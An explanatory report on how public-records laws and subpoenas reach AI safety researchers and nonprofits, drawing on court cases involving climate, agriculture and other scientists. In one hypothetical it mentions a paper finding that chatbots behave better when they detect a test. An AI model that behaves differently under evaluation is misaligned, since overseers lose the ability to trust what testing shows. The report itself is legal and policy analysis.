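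If the FTC did demand an outside group's records about an incident, the group would have a hard time claiming retaliation, even if it had criticized the FTC, because the incident would give the agency an obvious reason to want the records. The group would have a better chance arguing that the request was too broad or would expose confidential sources.

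## Which AI researchers must answer public-records requests, and what can they withhold?

AI researchers at public universities and government institutes must answer public-records requests, while those at private universities and nonprofits usually don't have to. Courts have often let public universities withhold drafts and private discussions of unpublished work, but emails about funding, publicity or legislation are harder to withhold. What they can withhold also depends on the state. In 2011 one activist group asked the universities of Virginia and Arizona for climate scientists' emails, and it lost in Virginia but won in Arizona.

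### AI groups at public institutions

The best-known AI safety group at an American public university is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control. Berkeley also has the AI Security Initiative, whose director, Jessica Newman, endorsed SB 53 in a California State Senate press release. The California Public Records Act covers both. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, says it doesn't matter who paid for a record or where it came from, as long as the university has it. A grant from a private foundation therefore doesn't exempt a Berkeley lab's files from the Act.

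In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act covers Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the AI governance researchers at Oxford's Martin School.

Few requests aimed at AI researchers are publicly documented. In March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, sent a request to the federal agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). The group asked for all messages containing "misinformation" or certain other words between the institute's staff and members of its consortium. The consortium had more than 200 members, including companies, universities and nonprofits, so the request could cover a private group's email to the institute if it contained just one of those words.

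Alliance Defending Freedom also used California's law to seek records about a UCLA center that studies the internet's effects on society, in its *Public Records Act Request*. The center works on technology and society more than on AI safety, but a request about Berkeley's AI groups could use almost identical wording.

Other requesters have focused more on what the government is doing. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies about the framework under which AI companies give the government early access to new models. It wanted to know who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority, and it sued on September 1, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) covered emails, texts, messaging apps and the names of anyone copied in. If an outside AI safety group had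 helped an agency test a model under the framework, its messages could be among the records.

Law Street Media's *FOIAengine* counted more than 100 public-records requests about AI to federal agencies. One came from a high school student in Illinois who asked the Education Department for its records on using AI in schools.

Nobody appears to have publicized a request for a particular AI safety professor's emails, so the exposure of a group like Berkeley's is still mostly potential. But requests for a named researcher's emails are common enough in other fields, and the misinformation researchers at the University of Washington received many. *Asa Bradman Emails* (2019) is a request sent to Berkeley about an environmental health researcher through MuckRock, a website that helps people file requests and posts the replies. Anyone could file the same request for an AI researcher's emails.

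### How a request works

The main rules differ between California, the US federal government and Britain.

| | California universities | US federal agencies | British universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask? | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| When is a first answer due? | 10 days, or up to 24 for a complex request | 20 working days, though agencies often miss this | 20 working days |
| What does the requester pay? | Usually only copying costs | Search and copying fees, often reduced or waived | Usually nothing, but a university can refuse if finding the records would cost over £450 |
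| What can the requester do after a refusal? | Sue the university | Appeal to the agency, then sue | Ask the university to review it, then go to the Information Commissioner and a tribunal |

The University of California must say within 10 days whether it will release any records, but it can take a "reasonable" time to produce them, according to its guide *The ABC's of Privacy & Public Records*. It can refuse a request that would be very burdensome if the public has little interest in the material, but the guide calls this very unusual.

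UC Davis' *What is this guide and how does it apply to me?* describes how a university handles a public-records request. A professor who receives one must forward it to the records office and preserve anything that might be relevant. The office asks the professor to find the records and explain any concerns about releasing them. Staff then black out exempt material, and the professor sees the result before it is released.

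The professor knows best which emails exist and what they mean, but has an interest in finding as few as possible. Phil Jones's emails about the requests to his climate research unit show how serious this conflict of interest can be. Under the Davis procedure, the professor advises on exemptions but the university applies them, and a requester who disagrees sues the university instead of the professor.

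A professor can also sue to stop their university from releasing records. Constance Iloh, an education researcher at UC Irvine, did this after Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn scientific papers, requested her correspondence with journals. The university had been ready to release it. She lost, but Retraction Watch's *Our two-year fight for the release of public records* (2023) says it took about two and a half years to get the records.

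In *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that messages about public business can be public records even when an employee keeps them on a private account. Otherwise, officials could avoid the law by switching phones. The court said an agency can usually let employees search their own devices and give sworn statements about anything they withhold. It added that not every message mentioning work is a public record. A complaint to a spouse that a colleague is an idiot usually isn't, but a report to a supervisor that the colleague is mismanaging a project might be.

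*Policy, Compliance, and Programmatic Agreements*, guidance for staff in the University of California's agriculture division, also lists Slack conversations, voice messages and Zoom recordings as possible public records.

### Virginia protected Michael Mann's emails

Because the University of Virginia is a state body, it could defeat Ken Cuccinelli's demand but had to answer records requests. In 2011 the American Tradition Institute, which opposed climate regulation, and Virginia legislator Robert Marshall requested Mann's emails. The university released about 1,000 documents and withheld about 12,000, according to IRE's *Virginia Supreme Court*.

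Virginia exempts information "of a proprietary nature" that university faculty produce or collect during scientific or scholarly research, as long as nobody has published, patented or publicly released it. The institute wanted "proprietary" to cover only information that gave the university a financial advantage over competitors, a reading that would have protected a drug formula but few of Mann's emails. The trial judge thought the word covered anything the university owned or controlled, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

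The Virginia Supreme Court sided with the university in 2014, reasoning that the legislature had wanted to protect research as well as commercial secrets. *The American Tradition Institute v. Rector & Visitors*, from the American Association of University Professors, quotes the harms the judges thought the exemption prevented, including damage to faculty recruitment and "impairment of free thought and expression". The judges relied partly on a sworn statement by the university's provost, John Simon, who said researchers elsewhere would be less able to work with Virginia's scientists if outsiders could read their messages.

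That is a sensible policy, but a generous reading of the statute. A university owns or controls nearly all its records, so the trial judge's definition of "proprietary" covers almost everything. Justice William Mims suggested that the legislature define the word better because it appears in many other parts of the records law, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Virginia Supreme Court Unanimously Supports Academic Freedom at the University of Virginia*. The court also let the university charge a reasonable fee for reviewing records to decide which were exempt. When a request covers thousands of emails, that fee can discourage a requester more than any exemption.

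Mann had joined the case himself because he thought the university wasn't doing enough to represent his interests.

### Arizona ordered the release of similar emails

In 2011, the American Tradition Institute, later renamed the Energy & Environment Legal Institute, also asked the University of Arizona for the emails of Malcolm Hughes and Jonathan Overpeck. Hughes co-wrote the original "hockey stick" papers with Mann and another scientist. The group's lawyer said the lawsuit was meant to "put false science on trial", and the group promised to keep "peppering" universities with similar requests, according to AAUP's *Energy & Environment Legal Institute v. Arizona Board of Regents*.

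Arizona's general records law presumes that records are open, but a public body can withhold some if releasing them would harm the best interests of the state. The University of Arizona argued that this covered unpublished data, drafts and critical comments scientists had exchanged before publication. The case moved between the trial and appeals courts for years. According to Fischer's *University of Arizona’s emails about global warming conspiracy must see the light*, Judge James Marner accepted that some of the emails might be unpublished research, drafts or plans for future studies, but rejected the argument that releasing them would be "contrary to the best interests of the state".

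In February 2018 the trial court gave the university 90 days to produce everything. The university appealed, with support from climate scientists and the drug company Pfizer. On August 29, 2018, the Arizona Supreme Court refused to delay the release or take up the university's petition, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Energy & Environment Legal Institute v. Arizona Board of Regents*. The university had to hand over the emails seven years after the request.

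### California protected a study of a ballot measure

The California case is the most relevant to AI policy because it involved research on a proposal that voters were about to decide. In July 2008 a center at UC Davis published a study of Proposition 2, a ballot measure against keeping egg-laying hens in small cages. Opponents cited the study in the official voter guide, where they argued that the measure would eliminate egg production in California. The Humane Society of the United States, an animal welfare group, requested records on the study's funding, preparation and publication to find out whether the egg industry had influenced it.

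The university released 356 pages and withheld about 3,100. The trial judge appointed a special master, an outside lawyer or expert who helps a court, to review the withheld pages. The special master found no improper influence but some of other kinds, mostly in about 89 pages of communications with industry. He recommended releasing everything that showed any influence. The judge disagreed and released only 28 pages.

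California has no specific exemption for research, so the university had to rely on a catchall exemption, which requires it to show that the public interest in withholding a record "clearly outweighs" the interest in releasing it. In *Humane Society of United States v. Superior Court* (Murray, 2013), a state appeals court found that it had done so, relying heavily on sworn statements by Daniel Sumner, the study's director. Sumner said researchers try out bad ideas, write in shorthand and settle questions in hallway conversations that leave no record, so outsiders could easily misread their emails. He also said that colleagues would give less candid criticism if they expected it to become public.

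The court agreed that the public should be able to check whether a private industry had shaped a public university's study just before an election. But it thought the published study already let other experts test its methods, and that disclosing half-finished conversations would add little.

The second part of that reasoning is open to question, because a published paper can show whether its calculations are right but not whether a company persuaded the researchers to drop an inconvenient result. The trial judge addressed this by having someone check every page for pressure or a quid pro quo. A university that applied the same exemption without an independent check would deserve less trust.

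The 28 pages that came out included emails from a Bank of America executive about possible funding for the study. The university had said it paid for the study itself. The appeals court thought the exemption plainly didn't apply to a message suggesting a bank had offered or contributed money, whether or not the offer was improper.

The decision did not create a general exemption for researchers. Murray wrote that the balance could favor disclosure in a case with different facts. A 2019 California bill would have exempted material including researchers' unpublished methods and correspondence (California Legislature, *Public records*, 2019), but it died early the next year.

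Iloh's case then showed that the protection is weaker for correspondence about published work. Journals had retracted or corrected four of her articles, at least partly because of unattributed text and faulty references. Retraction Watch wanted only correspondence from January 2019 onward, after all four had been published. In 2023 the appeals court held that releasing it would reveal nothing about her unpublished research and that the public had a strong interest in how a state university handles such problems. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Correspondence About UC Irvine Professor's Alleged Plagiarism Is Public Record* quotes the court as calling her worries about academic freedom "legitimate", but they didn't outweigh that interest.

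### West Virginia treated publication as a government decision

Highland Mining, a coal company, wanted to expand a surface mine in West Virginia. Environmental groups challenging the project in federal court cited research by Michael Hendryx, a West Virginia University professor who had linked surface mining to birth defects, cancer and poor quality of life. Highland subpoenaed the university for records about three of his articles. After the judge kept the health claims out of the lawsuit, Highland withdrew the subpoenas and told the university it would ask for the same information under the state's public-records law.

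An AI company could also file a public-records request for a Berkeley professor's emails after a court found them irrelevant to its lawsuit, because records law doesn't require requested records to be relevant to a lawsuit.

The university initially refused to release anything, which the trial judge called "stonewalling". It eventually produced 2,364 documents, withheld 772 and said that more than 240,000 might be relevant.

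In 2015 the state supreme court let the university withhold most of the research material under an exemption for "internal memoranda". Such exemptions usually protect the advice officials give each other before making a decision. Highland objected that Hendryx hadn't been making policy for anyone, and that the university had said its professors' findings were not its official position. Workman (2015), in *Highland Mining Company v. West Virginia University School of Medicine*, accepted both facts but ruled that the relevant decision was whether and how to publish an article. Drafts, data compilations, emails about the analysis and peer reviews could reveal how Hendryx had reached that decision.

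By contrast, the trial judge in the Humane Society case had refused to apply California's protection for government deliberations to academic research. An argument that worked in one state may not be available to a professor in another.

The West Virginia exemption didn't protect an email about a possible speaking engagement, because Hendryx's research was already finished and the message was about publicity. Workman also noted that the exemption doesn't apply when there is evidence of government misconduct, crime or fraud. An AI lab whose emails suggested that someone had invented test results would have trouble claiming it.

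In *Highland Mining Company v. West Virginia University School of Medicine*, the court refused to create a separate exemption for academic freedom because the legislature hadn't written one. Ketchum (2015) dissented on this point, warning of "FOIA witch hunts", and would have let the university withhold everything. The majority sent the case back so that Highland could narrow its requests, and told the trial judge to decide whether the university owed the company legal fees.

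| State | Basis for withholding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2014 | Exemption for "proprietary" university research | Mann's emails stayed private |
| Arizona, 2018 | Best interests of the state | The university had to release the emails |
| California, 2013 | Public interest in withholding "clearly outweighs" the interest in release | Most prepublication records stayed private; a bank's emails about funding came out |
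| West Virginia, 2015 | Exemption for internal memoranda | Research discussions stayed private; an email about publicity did not |

The wording of the laws explains only part of the difference. Under both Arizona and California law, judges weighed competing public interests in scientists' unpublished work, and they reached opposite conclusions. The age of the emails may have mattered, since those in the Arizona case were at least six years old when the trial judge issued his final order. Still, a university in a state with a balancing test can't be sure of being allowed to withhold even draft papers.

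### Data from federal grants

A separate federal rule can apply to research data held by private universities and nonprofits. In 1998 Congress passed the Shelby Amendment, which told the White House budget office to make data from federally funded research available through the Freedom of Information Act. Scientists objected that companies could use the amendment to harass them, and the budget office wrote a much narrower rule than the amendment seemed to require.

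Under that rule, someone can request data produced under a federal grant only if the government has used the published findings to develop an action with the force of law, such as a regulation. The agency that made the grant must then get the data from the researchers. The rule covers the factual records needed to check the findings, but not drafts, peer reviews, plans for future research, messages to colleagues, trade secrets or personal medical information.

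Suppose the National Science Foundation pays a Stanford lab to test whether AI models can help people hack power stations. Under this disclosure rule, an AI company could request the underlying test data if the Commerce Department relied on the published results in a binding export regulation, but not if a federal institute merely cited them in voluntary guidance. Much federal AI safety guidance has been voluntary, so the disclosure rule has probably had little effect on AI researchers so far.

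A researcher's grant application is easier to obtain because the funding agency already has a copy. UC Davis tells faculty that the agency will contact them before releasing a grant file and ask which parts they consider proprietary.

### Britain's research exemption

When critics asked for the Climatic Research Unit's data, Britain's public-records law had no exemption specifically for ongoing research. One exemption covered information that a public body already intended to publish, but researchers often publish their conclusions without all the raw data or notes behind them. In 2012, a parliamentary committee reviewing the law recommended better protection for research, similar to Scotland's.

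Parliament added the exemption in 2014, as section 22A of the Freedom of Information Act. A university can use it for information from a research program if three things are true:

- The program is still going on, and someone plans to publish a report of it.
- Releasing the information before publication would probably harm the research, its participants, the university or someone else.
- The public interest in withholding it outweighs the interest in releasing it.

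The exemption can apply even if the planned report won't include the requested information. An Oxford team testing AI models could withhold its raw logs even if it meant to publish only a summary. But the exemption is for continuing research, so once the team had published its final report, it would need another reason to withhold the logs. It could argue, for example, that a company had supplied them in confidence.

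The exemption might not have helped the Climatic Research Unit much. Many of the requests it received were about work it had already published, and Britain has separate rules for environmental information. Most AI research falls under the ordinary act, although a study of data centers' electricity use might not.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder whose projects include AI safety research, is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The Act still covers the universities it funds, so someone could ask them for their copies of the agency's emails.

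### A request to a Berkeley professor

Suppose a Berkeley professor has published a paper showing that chatbots behave better when they detect a test. She has also advised a nonprofit on a state bill that would require such tests. An AI company asks the university for her drafts, peer reviews, emails with funders, messages to the nonprofit and texts on her personal phone. The likely answers below are inferences from the California decisions.

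| Record | Likely result under California law |
|---|---|
| Draft papers | Withheld |
| Peer reviews | Withheld, unless they are about correcting the paper after publication |
| Emails with funders | Offers and terms released; discussion of unpublished research may stay private |
| Messages to the nonprofit about the bill | Mostly released |
| Texts on her personal phone | Same as an email with the same content |

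The drafts are the easiest to protect. Drafts of the Davis egg study stayed protected even though the Humane Society asked for them after the study was published, so publishing a paper doesn't automatically make the work behind it public. But Berkeley would have to prove that disclosure would do harm. The professor would probably have to give a sworn statement like Sumner's, explaining how her team works and who would stop speaking frankly if the drafts were released.

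The same argument covers reviewers' comments on the paper before publication. If a reader later found an error and the journal asked her to explain it, her emails with the journal about it would look more like Iloh's. A company trying to discredit the paper would probably want those emails most, and she would have the weakest grounds for withholding them.

A foundation's email offering $500,000 for the project would probably be disclosed, as the bank's emails were. So would a condition that she publish before the legislature voted, because it would bear on whether the funder influenced her work. If a program officer with technical training suggested a better statistical test, Berkeley could argue that this was ordinary research advice. The trial judge in the Humane Society case said that whether an outsider's editorial comments are improper depends on the circumstances, so someone would have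 to read each message.

The messages to the nonprofit are the hardest to withhold. UC Davis says faculty communications with outsiders are likely to be public records if they fall outside the professor's research and independent scholarly activities. Advice on how to win over a hesitant senator would fall outside that work, and releasing it would not reveal how she does her research. If a message also described unpublished results, Berkeley could black out that part.

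The professor might answer that she advised the nonprofit in her own time. When Newman endorsed SB 53, the press release said she was speaking in a personal capacity and not for Berkeley. That helps, but it may not be enough. Iloh had submitted her articles on her own behalf, and her university had neither paid for the studies nor owned any rights in them. The court still treated her correspondence as public records because the articles were about her field and her job included research. The professor's advice on AI testing is also closely connected to her job. She would have a better argument for withholding messages about a bill outside her field, such as one on housing.

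If she had also emailed the senator, the company would have a better chance of getting those emails from Berkeley than from the senator's office. A different law covers the California legislature's records, and it exempts correspondence with individual members.

Berkeley would probably ask her to search her own phone for the texts. A text to a graduate student about a failed experiment would be a public record, but the university could withhold it for the same reason it could withhold the drafts. The university would probably have to release a text to the nonprofit's director saying "the senator will drop the testing clause if we push." A text telling her husband that she hates the senator probably wouldn't be a public record.

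Even if Berkeley withheld a message, the company might learn who sent it. The trial judge in the Humane Society case ordered the university to release the names of people who appeared in the withheld documents, except the egg producers who had supplied data. If an employee of the AI company had commented on one of the professor's drafts, a similar order could reveal the employee's name but not the comments. Berkeley could argue that the employee, like the egg producers, had helped on the understanding that the university would keep its source confidential. It should raise the point early, because the Humane Society case lasted nearly five years and the appeals court refused to consider several arguments when it found no record that anyone had made them at trial.

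## Do these demands deter research and advocacy, and when does disclosure serve the public?

Demands for private communications probably deter some research and advocacy, but nobody has measured how much. In the most relevant study, half of a group of scientists said they had changed the wording of their grant proposals after politicians attacked their work, and about a sixth had dropped a study. Forced disclosure has also exposed serious deception, most famously by tobacco companies. AI safety groups have interests on both sides, since they want to keep their own emails private but learn a lot from AI companies' emails.

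### How a failed demand can deter

The University of Virginia spent more than $350,000 on legal fees resisting Ken Cuccinelli's demands before the state supreme court heard his appeal. Smaller groups face the same problem with less money. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed would have to pay for extensive searches if they complied, and that fighting would cost them just as much.

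Insurers and funders may also become wary of the group. Tyler Johnston has said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of OpenAI's subpoena. A foundation officer who expects lawyers to read her emails with one nonprofit may give the grant to another, and the first nonprofit might never find out why.

Finally, people may stop writing things down. This protects them from embarrassment, but a lab that no longer records why it excluded a test result will find its own mistakes harder to catch.

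### What researchers say they changed

Kempner's *The Chilling Effect* (2008) studied scientists whose federal health grants had come under political attack in 2003. Most worked on sexual behavior, drug use or HIV. A congressman had tried to cancel five grants, and a committee staffer then accidentally sent the National Institutes of Health (NIH) a list of more than 250, which a conservative Christian lobbying group had compiled. The NIH reviewed and defended all the grants, and no one lost funding.

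Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists two to three years later, then surveyed all 162. Eighty-two replied:

- 51% had removed potentially controversial words, such as "gay" or "needle-exchange", from later proposals to the NIH.
- 24% had gone further. This included 17% who dropped a study or chose not to renew one, and 7% who reframed their work to make it less politically sensitive.
- Four people had changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy.

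The study's abstract says that a quarter of the scientists eliminated entire topics, which overstates the detailed results.

One scientist explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Many others also thought such changes in wording were cosmetic, and all but eight of those surveyed had applied to the NIH again. But the new wording made the research harder to find in the agency's public database, even though the attack that prompted it was intended to expose how the government spent its money.

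Kempner acknowledged that the study could not show that the controversy caused these changes. The scientists were recalling decisions from years earlier, and the study had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list. Half of those she contacted didn't reply, and they may have been more frightened or less interested than the rest. Three people declined to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the study's data.

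The scientists also faced a threat to their grants, not a demand for their emails. They could reduce that threat by choosing different words, but a professor can't change what is already in the files once the university receives a records request. The study is therefore better evidence that political attacks change behavior than it is of how much a subpoena changes it.

In a more recent survey, *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) did ask about legal threats. They got responses from 112 cybersecurity researchers and journalists, who often annoy companies by publishing flaws in their products. Among those who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. Yet 44% of all respondents said that fear of legal threats had affected what they did, including some who had never received one.

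Those results are compatible, because abandoning a finished report is hard and can look like an admission of error, whereas a researcher can easily decide not to start the next one without anyone else noticing. Counting retractions after a subpoena would therefore miss much of the deterrence. But the survey's volunteers were not a random sample, only 17% of those who had been threatened had received a subpoena or demand for information, and the question about fear also covered threats from criminals.

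Some misinformation researchers have also reported death threats, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack*. Demands for their records have continued since Stanford cut back its Internet Observatory. In early 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom demanded ten categories of records from Indiana University about its social media research center, Just Security reported.

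The effect of any one of these pressures is hard to separate from the rest. Bright Line Watch, a research group, surveyed 760 political scientists during Donald Trump's second term, and about a fifth said they were avoiding certain research topics, though they mainly blamed the wider political environment, according to Times Higher Education. Elephant in the Lab tried to avoid relying on self-reports by treating how often disinformation researchers post online as a sign of the field's health. That is a good idea, but researchers can also post less because they have lost funding or grown tired of a platform.

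### Evidence from AI policy groups

The evidence about AI groups is mostly anecdotal. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that several things about OpenAI's foundation had unsettled nonprofit leaders, including the subpoenas and the foundation's close ties to the business. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI policy groups about whether they dropped a project, lost a partner or softened a report.

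The demands did not silence their best-known recipients. By telling his story, Nathan Calvin drew far more attention to OpenAI's conduct than Encode could normally have attracted. Such publicity can also bring in donations, though neither Encode nor The Midas Project appears to have published figures showing that it did.

In Kempner's study, 10% of the scientists felt proud to be on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some called it a "badge of honor". But Kempner found that even scientists who said the attack had strengthened their commitment were censoring themselves. Calvin's defiance is likewise little evidence of what other nonprofits now put in their emails, and a group that stopped criticizing OpenAI probably wouldn't announce it.

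### What forced disclosure has revealed

The best argument for compulsory disclosure is that people who are hiding something rarely volunteer it. For decades, American tobacco companies publicly disputed that smoking caused cancer. Leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s exposed millions of pages of their internal documents, many of which the companies had tried to keep secret by claiming they were legal advice. In a 1969 memo, someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on such documents when she ruled that the major companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

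No voluntary disclosure policy would have produced those documents. A narrow request might not have either, because outsiders didn't know which memos existed.

Records requests have also exposed funding that readers of scientific papers should have known about. Willie Soon, whose 2003 paper with Sallie Baliunas had angered Phil Jones, worked at a research center run jointly by Harvard and the Smithsonian. In 2015 Greenpeace and another group released documents they had obtained from the Smithsonian, which showed that Soon had received more than $1.2 million from fossil-fuel interests over about a decade and had not disclosed this in at least 11 papers. In reports to his funders, he described papers as "deliverables". Soon denied that money had influenced his conclusions. The funding doesn't prove those conclusions wrong, but journal editors and readers could not take it into account while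 it was hidden.

Knowing how much a company gave doesn't always reveal how much influence it had. Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million to start the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics who emphasized exercise in preventing obesity and, critics said, played down diet. The funding was public by August 2015, but the network's president, a University of Colorado professor, maintained that Coca-Cola wasn't in charge. Emails made public that November showed the company had helped choose the group's leaders and edit its mission statement. The university returned $1 million, and the network closed within weeks.

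Lawsuits against the seed and pesticide company Monsanto produced similar evidence about scientific reports. People who blamed its weedkiller Roundup for their cancer obtained an email in which an executive suggested that Monsanto write part of a paper and that outside researchers "just edit & sign their names", according to Fortune (2017). The company denied that Roundup caused cancer. The academic study *Suborning science for profit* used litigation documents to argue that Monsanto had also organized campaigns to get journal articles retracted.

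Even reliable documents can make a company's influence look larger than it was. Retraction Watch's *Unearthed emails* (2017) reported that Monsanto had close ties to at least four critics of a paper on genetically modified food that a journal later retracted. But many other scientists had criticized the paper on its merits.

### Kevin Folta's emails

The hardest case to judge is Kevin Folta's. Folta, a plant scientist at the University of Florida who defends genetically modified (GM) crops, had answered questions on GMO Answers, a website that biotechnology companies funded and the public relations firm Ketchum ran. He wrote in *Anti-GMO activists misusing FOIA chills science debate, research* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that he learned in early February 2015 that someone had requested his emails going back to 2012.

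The request came from US Right to Know, a nonprofit that gets money from the organic food industry. In *An Open Letter to Professor Kevin Folta on FOIA Requests*, the group's director, Gary Ruskin, wrote that companies were using professors' reputation for independence to sell their products. He wanted to know what the professors had done for Ketchum, Monsanto, and other companies and trade groups he listed.

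The emails showed that Monsanto had given $25,000 for Folta's public outreach and that the industry had paid for trips to testify before legislators. He had promised Monsanto "a solid return on the investment". Ketchum had several times sent him draft answers for the website, and he used them almost word for word, which he later said was a mistake. *Following criticism, PLOS removes blog defending scrutiny of science* (2015), from GMWatch, a site that opposes GM crops, pointed out that only two months earlier he had said he had "nothing to do with Monsanto".

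According to Northern Ag Network's *Activists Targeting Ag Professors Through Open-Record Requests*, Folta replied that Monsanto had never funded his research and that the grant paid for travel, venues and students' lunches but paid him no salary. No evidence emerged that Monsanto had changed his scientific results. But the draft answers were a problem because visitors to the website thought they were reading a professor's own words.

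Jack Payne, the university vice president who oversaw Folta's department, described death threats and online posts about Folta's dead mother in *Activists misuse open records requests to harass researchers* (2015). He also said lawyers had spent months reviewing Folta's correspondence. One website falsely claimed that Monsanto had paid Folta $25,000 to write a particular article, according to The NESS (2015), a blog sympathetic to him. The university gave the Monsanto money to a campus food pantry because of the threats, Feedstuffs (2015) reported.

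Folta at first expected the request to help him. In a February 2015 post, he predicted a "total backfire" and said Michael Mann had only gained credibility from Climategate (Folta, 2015). He was too optimistic, perhaps because Folta's own emails contained something he had to apologize for.

In 2017 Folta sued The New York Times for libel over a front-page article based partly on his emails, and lost. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Granting Defendants’ Motion for Final Summary Judgment* (2019), the judge believed that Folta had acted out of concern for science, not in exchange for money, and said some of the other professors in the article had much deeper ties to industry. But Florida law protects a "fair and accurate" report of government records, and the newspaper did not have to include every sentence that made him look better. A professor whose emails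 become public may therefore have little legal remedy if journalists accurately quote the worst lines.

Payne's defense of Folta is weaker than it appears. Payne agreed that Folta's emails with agricultural companies should be public, and those are most of what Ruskin said he wanted. He objected to searching 4,600 pages for embarrassing sentences, but did not mention the $25,000 grant. His best example was another professor, Joy Rumble, who received a request after answering a question or two on the website. If so little can attract a request, a young researcher has good reason to avoid talking to the public.

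Folta's critics later gained another argument. Biofortified (2018), a website that had republished his post about the request, reported that he had agreed to about 120 hours of work at $600 an hour for a law firm representing the agrochemical company Bayer. He had told the university, but his page on its website still said he declined paid consulting. Folta maintained that the work was not consulting.

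The request revealed facts that people listening to Folta's advice deserved to know, but some of those who read the emails used them to lie about him and threaten him. US Right to Know is responsible for how it presented the emails, but it would be unfair to blame it for every threat from a stranger.

### AI companies' critics use the same tools

People tend to approve of these tools when they dislike the target. In his libel suit, Folta subpoenaed Ruskin and two colleagues for testimony and documents, including their messages to the Times. This time Ruskin was the one objecting to an opponent's sweeping demand. He said his subpoena alone would have required more than 100,000 documents, and Folta withdrew it after Ruskin's lawyers moved to quash it, Freedom of the Press Foundation reported.

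AI safety groups also use documents made public by lawsuits and leaks. Greg Brockman's private journal became public because of a lawsuit, and leaked documents in 2024 helped force OpenAI to drop its restrictions on departing employees. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about the safety of its chatbot's users, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). A group that calls every demand for internal emails intimidation will find it hard to justify quoting emails that such demands make public.

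It can still consistently object to OpenAI's subpoenas. OpenAI was a party to Musk's lawsuit and the states were investigating its own product, whereas Encode was a bystander that had filed a brief. A large company can also pay lawyers to review its documents without stopping its other work, while a group as small as Encode can't. These are reasons to treat the demands differently, whoever is right about AI.

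### Where to draw the line

The Society of Environmental Journalists noted little agreement on which of a researcher's emails should be private. People have proposed several rules, but the cases above show problems with most of them.

| Case | What disclosure revealed | Would funding records have been enough? | Who held the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | What the companies knew about smoking | No | Private companies |
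| Soon | Undisclosed industry money | Mostly | The Smithsonian, which is largely government-funded |
| Coca-Cola | The company's role in running a group | No | A public university |
| Folta | A grant, paid travel and scripted answers | Only for the grant and travel | A public university |
| Encode on SB 53 | Nothing, because Encode refused | No | A private nonprofit |

One proposal is to disclose funding but protect drafts. That would have revealed Soon's contracts, which were the main story in that case. But it would have hidden Ketchum's draft answers and Coca-Cola's edits to a mission statement, because those were drafts.

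A better rule would depend on who took part in the conversation. Comments from a co-author or peer reviewer could stay private, while a funder's suggestions about what to publish would not. California's courts did something similar with the egg study, where an outside reviewer read the withheld pages for signs of improper influence. The rule would be harder to apply to AI research, because companies such as Google and OpenAI employ many of the field's best researchers. Someone would have to read the emails to learn whether a Google scientist who suggested deleting a paragraph from a Berkeley paper was correcting an error or protecting an employer.

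Another proposal is to allow narrow requests and reject sweeping ones. This would have stopped OpenAI from demanding everything about SB 53 while letting it ask about Musk's money. It would also have worked for Folta, since a search for his messages with Monsanto, Ketchum and the trade groups would have found all the important emails. It would have failed in the tobacco cases, where lawyers had to search broadly before they knew what to ask for. Judges can address this by allowing a narrow request first and widening it if the initial documents justify it.

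Some people would make disclosure depend on public money. Taxpayers support Folta's university, so they can check what he does there, while private citizens should be able to campaign together to change a law without reporting to their opponents. This is a good reason for records laws to cover universities and not nonprofits. But it has an odd result in Folta's case, since US Right to Know could request his emails and he could not request theirs. Public money also can't be the only test, because tobacco and AI companies are private and can do a great deal of harm. For private organizations, it makes more sense to require some specific evidence of wrongdoing before forcing them to disclose records.

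Critics of the Folta request often focus on the requester's motives. Respectful Insolence's *“Transparency” should not equal a license to harass scientists* (2016) called US Right to Know an anti-GMO group that was out to harass Folta. Motive is a poor test for records requests because it is easy to hide, and because a hostile requester and a curious journalist would receive the same emails. Motive matters more when the demand comes from an official who can punish the recipient, which is why Media Matters could use the Texas attorney general's own statements against him.

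Cost may be the easiest problem to fix. Grimmelmann told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. If a wealthy company had to pay for the searches it demanded from small outsiders, it would have a reason to ask only for what it needed. Making the requester pay would be a mistake for public-records requests, because a university could then use its legal bills to deter journalists and small nonprofits.

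## What can a group do before and after a demand arrives?

A group can limit the damage mostly by preparing. It can decide how long to keep messages, keep its funding records in order and learn how to stop automatic deletion at short notice. Once a demand arrives, it should preserve what it has, object in writing before the deadline and negotiate what it hands over. In February 2026 a New York judge let prosecutors read a defendant's chats with an AI chatbot, and in May a Delaware judge penalized wrestling executives whose Signal messages had disappeared. Climate scientists have had a legal defense fund since 2011, but AI researchers don't appear to have one.

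### Preparing before a demand

| Measure | Why it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Written retention schedule | Leaves fewer old messages to search, and shows that the group deleted the rest for ordinary reasons | The group may later want what it deleted |
| Separate work and personal accounts | Nobody has to search family messages for work ones | Some inconvenience, and staff have to stick to it |
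| Clear funding records | The group can quickly answer a question about one funder | Bookkeeping, and a tidy list of donors is easy to demand |
| Agreement with university partners | The group hears about a records request before the university releases its messages | Time to negotiate; the university must still obey the law |
| Insurance | May pay for a lawyer | Premiums, and some policies don't cover subpoenas |
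| Publishing data and methods | Leaves less to demand | Staff time, and some AI test data could help people misuse a model |

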